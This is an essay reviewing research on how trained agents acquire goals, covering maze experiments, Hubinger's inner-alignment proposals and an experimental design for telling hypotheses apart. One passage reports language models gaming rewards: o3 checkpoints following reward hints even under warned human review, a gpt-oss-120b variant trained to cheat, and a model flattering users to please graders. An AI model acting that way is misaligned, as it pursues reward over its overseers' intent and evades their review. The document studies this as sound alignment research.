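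This is a promising way to separate a wrong belief from a wrong goal, but the evidence is still weak. The real grid predicted the model's moves better overall than the reconstructed map did. Some agreement would also arise by chance, because in an open grid two of the four possible moves often shorten the route. Most importantly, the team has not shown that the model uses the information the probe reads. Replacing activations in a single layer at the probed positions didn't change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the team replaced activations in every layer at once.

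### Whether a measure of goal-directedness can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. In their view, such a measure shows how well a system fits the model a researcher has chosen for it, not a property of the system itself.

Their most persuasive argument is that we can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and an agent's behaviour so far may fit both versions. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece or any piece. It may want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it, and it might be satisfied with the protein alone. Looking inside the mouse may not answer the question either, because a mouse could learn to look for cheese while representing only "something yellow". What it is looking for would then depend partly on what is yellow in its environment.

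Rajcic and Søgaard also describe cases that seem to be problems for the behavioural measures. If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good for a cheese-seeker, so wandering at random is optimal. A stone that can't move does as well at getting cheese as any stone could. These cases don't seem to be serious problems for MEG, which gives a score of zero when an agent can't affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score available in such cases, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. But a score of zero is reasonable if MEG measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues say it does, because behaviour in a maze without cheese provides no evidence about whether the agent wants cheese.

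Behaviour is harder to interpret when two mice are after the same cheese, because the best move for each depends on what the other will do and on what each expects the other to expect. A mouse that moves away from the cheese might be bluffing or might have a poor sense of smell. The calculations quickly become impractical, so researchers have to simplify them, for example by assuming that the mice are cooperating.

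They object to methods based on networks' internals because different networks can achieve the same goal in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This shows that goals have no obvious signature in raw weights, but they may still leave a trace. The Sokoban researchers, for example, found the same planning mechanism in several separately trained networks.

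Rajcic and Søgaard discuss and largely accept the reply that a measure can be useful without being objective in their sense. They ask researchers to state the assumptions behind a measure and use it only where those assumptions are reasonable. They would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations with several agents, though they concede that such simulations may become outdated as people use AI systems in new ways.

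Levine is more optimistic, and wants precise definitions of goals and beliefs for measuring how far an AI system has either. He agrees that attributing goals to a calculator or a compiler is a mistake. But when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even the person who gave it the task will ask what it was trying to do, and the answer helps predict what it will do next.

The two positions are closer than they seem. A score always depends on which goals, variables and situations a researcher includes, but once those are fixed, it is no longer a matter of opinion. Whether a mouse wants cheese may have no single answer, because wanting cheese can mean many things. But researchers who disagree about theory should still get the same result when they test whether "cheese" predicts the mouse's choices better than "corner" in mazes where the two are far apart.

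## Experiments that could tell the hypotheses apart

In 2019, Evan Hubinger proposed five experiments on the goals of trained agents. Researchers have since run versions of most of them, but rarely on agents with a built-in planner, and no published experiment seems to compare all three hypotheses directly. To do that, researchers would first decide which goal counts as simple and which as conspicuous, then train agents with and without planners in the same mazes.

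### Five proposals from 2019

*Concrete experiments in inner alignment* proposes a test that uses a *reward side-channel*. The agent sees its latest reward as part of each observation and has a memory to track the total. After training, the experimenter changes the displayed reward. For example, a mouse trained to find cheese might now see +1 when it reaches a bell and 0 when it reaches cheese. If it still seeks cheese, or fails at both, training has probably built the goal into its weights. If it switches from cheese to the bell, it has learned to pursue whatever raises the displayed reward.

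Hubinger would compare this mouse with one that never sees its reward and one that sees in advance what each move will earn. A mouse that sees rewards in advance could follow the new display just by picking the largest number, so its success wouldn't show that it plans.

No one seems to have published this test on a maze agent, but there are similar tests on language models. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a model gets an instruction to output one kind of number and a hint that the opposite kind will earn reward. Later checkpoints from OpenAI's o3 training followed the hint more often than earlier ones. The later checkpoints also followed hints labelled "score" or "grade", but not "cost" or "loss", so they weren't just copying whatever stood out. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt included a warning that humans would review its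 reasoning.

One weakness of testing a model with a displayed hint is that a capable model may notice the test. Højmark and colleagues give an example of a model that sided with users because it thought graders would reward that. Partly for this reason, they changed models' beliefs through further training instead. Their method also detected a known difference between models. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat for reward, compared with 33 in the original.

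The lever test is a proposed way to detect *cross-episodic objectives*. In it, an agent can pull a lever to raise its reward in the next episode. Krueger and colleagues ran a similar experiment. A commenter on Hubinger's post explains why pulling the lever needn't reveal an unintended goal. If training scrambles an agent's weights after every failed episode and leaves them alone after every success, the agents that eventually survive will be those that also make later episodes succeed, so the training method itself has selected for this behaviour. Hubinger accepted that one could blame the training objective instead of the agent's goal. In an extension of the test, a planning agent is told about the lever, so that even a naive planner could work out the benefit. If the agent then pulls the lever without ever having been rewarded for doing so, selection is a less likely explanation.

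The *objective unidentifiability* proposal bears most directly on the dispute between the three hypotheses. Experimenters train an agent in an environment where several simple goals would earn the same reward, then test it in one where those goals would lead to different actions. The coin, key and coloured-object experiments all follow this plan. Hubinger also suggested changing the network's size or inductive biases to see whether it learns a different proxy, and thought the experiment might need a network with a built-in optimisation step. The published versions used ordinary model-free agents.

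The *zero-shot objectives* proposal is to have a language model act in an environment, use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from its actions, and measure how coherent that function is. Hubinger reasoned that a model that could play an unfamiliar game from its rules alone must have learned some kind of optimisation. A coherent reward function would support this, though inverse reinforcement learning returns some reward function for any behaviour. The preference scores that Brown and Young fitted are one way to measure coherence. Arghal and colleagues tested how well a language model moves through grids, but they didn't infer a reward function or compare the model with an agent trained on the task, so the proposal has been only partly tested.

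*Robust reward learning* concerns planners that predict reward. Experimenters compare the predictor with the true reward, retrain it on inputs where the two differ most, and see whether the difference shrinks. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) shows what the comparison alone can reveal. A network learned to predict reward from recordings of an expert moving around a small grid. The true reward was 1 when the agent covered a goal block and 0 otherwise. The network learned to output 0 when a goal block was visible and 1 when none was. This worked in training because the block disappeared exactly when the agent covered it. When the experimenters removed the block, the network predicted a reward of 1. A planner using this predictor would have a reason to destroy the goal block instead of reaching it.

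That result also makes the salience hypothesis easier to believe, because "no block in view" is easy to detect in an image and few people would have listed it as a candidate goal. Training against an adversary, the second half of the proposal, seems untested on a planning agent.

### A green arrow in a larger maze

Hubinger later worked out objective unidentifiability in more detail. An agent learns to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the exit. The experimenter then puts it in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. The agent may wander, leave by the exit or go to the arrow. If the designers wanted it to leave, only going to the arrow would show that it was competently pursuing the wrong goal.

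Hubinger expected agents to favour proxies that are easy to achieve and simple to specify in terms of the agent's input, and wanted environments containing some proxies with these properties and some without. The environment should also be fairly natural, because it isn't surprising that an agent learns the wrong goal if the designers deliberately made two goals earn identical rewards.

Another prediction was about which failures would appear first. A cleaning robot might value sweeping, which cleans the room as a side effect, or it might value having dirt in its dustpan and clean the room to get it. Hubinger expected the first kind of proxy to show up earlier because the second requires the robot to look ahead. Comparing this order in planners and non-planners could be useful.

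Rohin Shah, who had drafted a similar proposal, doubted that agents trained in simple mazes would cope with a larger one at all. Shah also disagreed that an agent needs internal search to fail in this way, because heuristics can carry over to new situations too. The later experiments with model-free agents support Shah on this point. They also mean that the arrow test can't distinguish a planner with one goal from a set of habits that happens to lead to the arrow.

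### Three kinds of agent in the same mazes

A fuller design could start with mazes that each contain three dishes: a red round one, a red square one and a blue round one. In training, the cheese always lies on the red round dish, whose position changes from maze to maze. A mouse can earn full reward by going to either the cheese or the red round dish. Because of the other two dishes, "go to something red" and "go to something round" don't reliably lead to the reward. The mouse can identify the cheese by colour alone, because nothing else is yellow, but it needs both colour and shape to identify the right dish.

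Three kinds of agent would train in these mazes:

- MuZero, which has a built-in planner.
- The DRC, the recurrent network that learned to plan in Sokoban.
- A plain convolutional network that processes each picture once and has no memory.

The agents should train until they earn the same average return in new mazes like those they trained on. If they trained for equal time instead, some would be less skilled, and it would be hard to tell whether differences in behaviour came from skill or from choice of goal. MuZero differs from the plain network in many ways besides planning, so a useful fourth agent would be a restricted MuZero that looks only one step ahead, which Hamrick and colleagues have already built.

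The experimenters would vary the diversity of training by using 10, 1,000 or 100,000 maze layouts, with walls in one style or many. The cheese must stay on the red round dish in all of them. If the extra mazes separated the cheese from the dish, training would penalise dish-seekers directly, and the experimenters couldn't tell whether variety alone had any effect.

In the test mazes, the cheese lies on the floor and the empty red round dish is elsewhere. The cheese and the dish should be equally far from the decision square, in steps and in a straight line, because the maze-solving network responded to both distances. Half of the agents would train with large, bright cheese and small, faint dishes, and the other half with the reverse.

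| Measurement | Simple goal | Heuristics | Salience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners trained with bright cheese | Choose the cheese | Choice varies with the walls | Choose the cheese |
| Planners trained with bright dishes | Choose the cheese | Choice varies with the walls | Choose the dish |
| Same objects and layout, new wall style | Same choice | Choice often changes | Same choice |
| More varied training | More planners settle on the cheese | Agents cope with more mazes, but no single target emerges | Little change while the same object stands out |
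| Agents without a planner | Less consistent than planners | Much like planners | Same choice as planners that process images similarly |

The simple-goal and salience hypotheses both predict that most planners trained with bright cheese will choose the cheese, so the agents trained with bright dishes are the most useful for telling the two apart. If most planners chose the dish even when the cheese was bright, either both predictions would be wrong or the experimenters would have misjudged what is simple or conspicuous to these networks. Changing the wall style tests the heuristics hypothesis.

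### Controls

Experimenters need to choose the measure of simplicity before training, because otherwise they could call any goal simple once an agent has learned it. Counting features is crude, but the result doesn't depend on which object is brighter. Brightness may affect an estimate of how much of the parameter space each goal fills. Faint cheese could shrink the region of networks that seek cheese, and the simple-goal hypothesis might then predict that the agent seeks the dish too. The design therefore cleanly tests only the version of the hypothesis based on description length.

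How easily the network finds an object depends on its brightness and on which colour channels (red, green or blue) it appears in, so the experimenters should repeat the test with other colours. They should also check the images at the resolution the network receives, in case a small object has disappeared.

Experiments need to test an agent's competence separately from its goal. If a mouse fails to reach a lone piece of cheese in a maze with unfamiliar walls, its choices there are weak evidence about its goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured competence by episode length, which averaged about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random. They also removed dead ends from their mazes so that one object could never block the only way to the other. To find out how often an agent hits an object by accident, they made one object invisible. The agent still stepped on it first about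 20% of the time, so they treated reaching an object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference for it.

Langosco and colleagues' formal test can also help. In a small grid, it classified two policies as agents, one that followed the goal when it moved and one that went to the goal's old position, but not a policy that had lost its competence. The test depends only on behaviour, so experimenters should also check that the DRC still plans in the new mazes. There is some reason to expect that it will, since Bush and colleagues found that their Sokoban agent, trained on levels with four boxes, still formed plans connecting boxes to targets in levels with five or six.

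Each condition needs many random seeds. With 20 seeds, two versions of the objects and three levels of diversity, each kind of agent needs 120 training runs. In a Sokoban study by Chung and colleagues, one run took about seven days on a single graphics processor for MuZero, two for the DRC and one for a plain network. At that rate, training all three kinds of agent would take 1,200 processor-days. Smaller mazes could greatly reduce this. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cut a training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes by simplifying their mazes, and the same proportional saving here would reduce the total to 20 processor-days.

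### Giving a planner more time to search

Because MuZero has a built-in planner, experimenters can test it without changing the trained network. They let it run more simulations before each move and watch whether its target changes. Suppose a mouse goes to the dish after 50 simulations and to the cheese after 500. Its reward predictor probably assigns more reward to the cheese, and the preference for the dish came from its value predictor or its policy prior. If the mouse instead goes to the dish more reliably after longer searches, its reward predictor probably assigns more reward to the dish, or its representation leaves out the cheese.

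The test is uninformative if the mouse gets worse at reaching anything, which is a real risk. When Hamrick and colleagues raised the number of simulations to 625, the median score fell 4.7 percentage points below that of MuZero with its usual search. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that longer searches helped much more in Go than in Ms. Pacman.

A longer search may also fail to overcome a strong habit. If the move towards the cheese has a prior of only 0.001 and the move towards the dish has a rescaled value of 0.1, the search won't try the cheese move until it has run roughly 6,000 simulations. An experimenter who stopped at 625 would see no change and might wrongly blame the reward predictor.

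Removing the prior, by giving every move the same probability, would be better. But He and colleagues found that without the prior, the search tries actions whose results MuZero's learned model predicts badly. The maze experiment could avoid this by using a perfect simulator and turning each simulated position into a hidden state with the mouse's own representation network. In a maze small enough to search to the end, the experimenters could remove the value predictor too. The mouse's choice would then depend only on how it represents the maze and what its reward predictor scores highly.

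Restoring the parts one at a time would show which one changes the target. If the mouse chooses the cheese when only the reward predictor is active, but chooses the dish once the value predictor is restored, the value predictor is responsible. The test can't show whether the value predictor has learned to value the dish for its own sake or overestimates the chance of finding cheese there.

### Exchanging predictors between agents

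Another way to locate a goal is to replace part of the mouse with the same part from another mouse. The experimenters would first train two donor mice in mazes where the cheese and the dish are always apart, rewarding one only for the cheese and the other only for the dish. They would then put each donor's reward predictor, and separately its value predictor, into the mouse whose goal they want to find.

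If the mouse always pursues the same target as the agent its reward predictor came from, that predictor holds the goal, and the rest of the mouse can work with a different one. The compression argument assumes this clean separation. If the target instead follows only the value predictor, the goal lies in the learned estimates of what will follow. If the target changes only when the experimenters replace both predictors, the goal is spread across them. A swap that changes the target in brick mazes but not in hedge mazes would support the heuristics hypothesis.

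The objects need to be close enough for the search to reach. When they are far away, the value predictor supplies most of the estimated return, and swapping the reward predictor may have no effect even if it has learned a clear goal.

The main difficulty is that separately trained networks store information in different ways. In *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) combined the image-processing half of one agent with the decision-making half of another. In a car-racing game with the same green background for both agents, the combined agent averaged 175 points when the halves were joined directly, and 822 after the team estimated a simple transformation between the two networks' representations. The same method did much worse in Lunar Lander, perhaps because small mismatches there can end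 in a crash.

A mouse that ignores its new predictor may therefore be unable to read it. As a control, the experimenters should exchange predictors between two mice that have the same known goal but different random seeds. If this exchange disrupts their behaviour, a failed exchange between mice with different goals is not evidence about their goals. The transformation could also match one mouse's representation of the cheese to the other's representation of the dish if the cheese lies on the dish in every pair of images used to estimate it.

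Training the parts on a shared representation avoids most of these problems. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) describes a planner whose designers train a separate reward component and then freeze it, along with the part that processes images. Only the part that predicts the effects of actions continues to change, so the planner's objective stays fixed. After one change to the environment, the planner used its old predictions and ranked a worse plan above a better one. Updating the predictions corrected the ranking. An observer could easily have mistaken that error for a change of goal. The maze experiment would instead keep the prediction component fixed and exchange the reward component. *AnyGoal* (2026) provides tools for a related test, which runs the same trained model with a planner on its original task and on a new goal.

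### How much twenty runs can show

Suppose that the simple-goal hypothesis predicts that planners will choose the cheese in 80% of training runs, and a rival predicts 50%. The experimenters train 20 mice with different seeds, and 16 choose the cheese. To compare the hypotheses, we divide the probability of this result under one by its probability under the other:

(0.8¹⁶ × 0.2⁴) / 0.5²⁰ ≈ 47

The result is 47 times as probable under the simple-goal hypothesis as under its rival. Someone who first thought the rival four times as likely should now think the simple-goal hypothesis about twelve times as likely as the rival.

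The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the number of runs. Four mice out of five is the same proportion, but it favours the simple-goal hypothesis by only 2.6 to 1. Testing one mouse in thousands of mazes doesn't make up for having few mice, because it only measures that mouse's preference more precisely. If 13 of the 20 mice chose the cheese, the evidence would slightly favour the rival hypothesis, even though most of the mice had done what the simple-goal hypothesis predicted.

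The calculation requires a numerical prediction from each hypothesis. The hypotheses' defenders haven't published such predictions, and the same result is less informative when the predictions are vague.

| What the simple-goal hypothesis predicts | What the rival predicts | Odds in favour of the simple-goal hypothesis after 16 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 47 to 1 |
| Either 80% or 20%, because nobody has said which goal is simple | 50% | 24 to 1 |
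| Any percentage, all equally likely | 50% | 10 to 1 |
| 80% | Any percentage, all equally likely | 4.6 to 1 |

The second row shows the problem with not fixing the measure of simplicity. The odds only halve, but 4 mice out of 20 would now support the hypothesis just as strongly as 16. In the last row, the rival hypothesis is the vague one, which makes it hard to refute. Shard theory has this problem if it allows any mixture of cheese-seeking and dish-seeking.

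Choosing a better test can help more than adding runs. Suppose the salience hypothesis predicts that mice will choose the cheese in 80% of runs when the cheese is bright and 20% when the dishes are bright, while a simple-goal hypothesis predicts 80% in both cases. Runs with bright cheese can't separate the two hypotheses. If 8 out of 10 mice trained with bright dishes still chose the cheese, the result would favour the simple-goal hypothesis by 4⁸/4², or 4,096 to 1. This calculation assumes that the predicted percentages are right and that the mice are competent. As the odds grow, an error in either assumption soon becomes a more likely explanation of the result than chance.

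### Predicting the next five moves

The study by Chung and colleagues is the closest existing example of how to compare the three kinds of agent. They trained MuZero, Thinker, the DRC and a plain network on Sokoban for 25 million steps each. They predicted each agent's next five actions and whether it would step on a randomly chosen blue square within five steps. The blue square had no effect on the game.

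The plans of MuZero and Thinker considerably improved predictions about both the agents' actions and the blue square. The internal activations of the DRC and the plain network moderately improved predictions about actions but didn't help with the blue square. Chung and colleagues suggest that the DRC and the plain network may ignore the square because it doesn't affect their reward. Similarly, the activations of a mouse that has learned to go to the dish might contain little about the cheese.

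Their other method needs no access to an agent's internal workings. They trained a model of the game and ran a copy of the agent inside it. This predicted the DRC and the plain network better than MuZero's plans predicted MuZero, mainly because the model was a nearly perfect copy of Sokoban. They then made the models worse by shrinking them, by randomly cancelling a quarter of the agent's moves or by misreporting its position. Action predictions generally worsened more when they came from simulation than when they came from plans, while the results for the blue square were mixed. They trained only one agent of each kind for these harder settings, so this comparison is less certain than the main result.

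Both methods could check the maze experiment. Experimenters could use simulation to search thousands of mazes for ones where a mouse would do something unexpected, then build those mazes to see whether it does. But a simulation copies the mouse's policy, so it can predict every move correctly without revealing whether the mouse has a goal. It may also be least reliable in the mazes that matter most. If its model was trained only on mazes with cheese on a dish, it may be wrong about what happens when the cheese is on the floor.

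Reading plans gives more information about how the mouse chooses, provided that the activations really contain a plan. Chung and colleagues couldn't establish this for the DRC or the plain network, since the networks' activations might have helped only by describing the board in a more convenient form. Bush and colleagues, and later Taufeeque and colleagues, largely settled the matter for the DRC by editing the plan and changing what the agent did. There is less evidence about the plain network. Chung and colleagues classify it as non-planning because such agents have no built-in planner, show no planning-like behaviour and usually do badly in games that require planning. If a plain network did well in the mazes, experimenters would need to probe and edit it in the same way before treating it as an agent without a planner.
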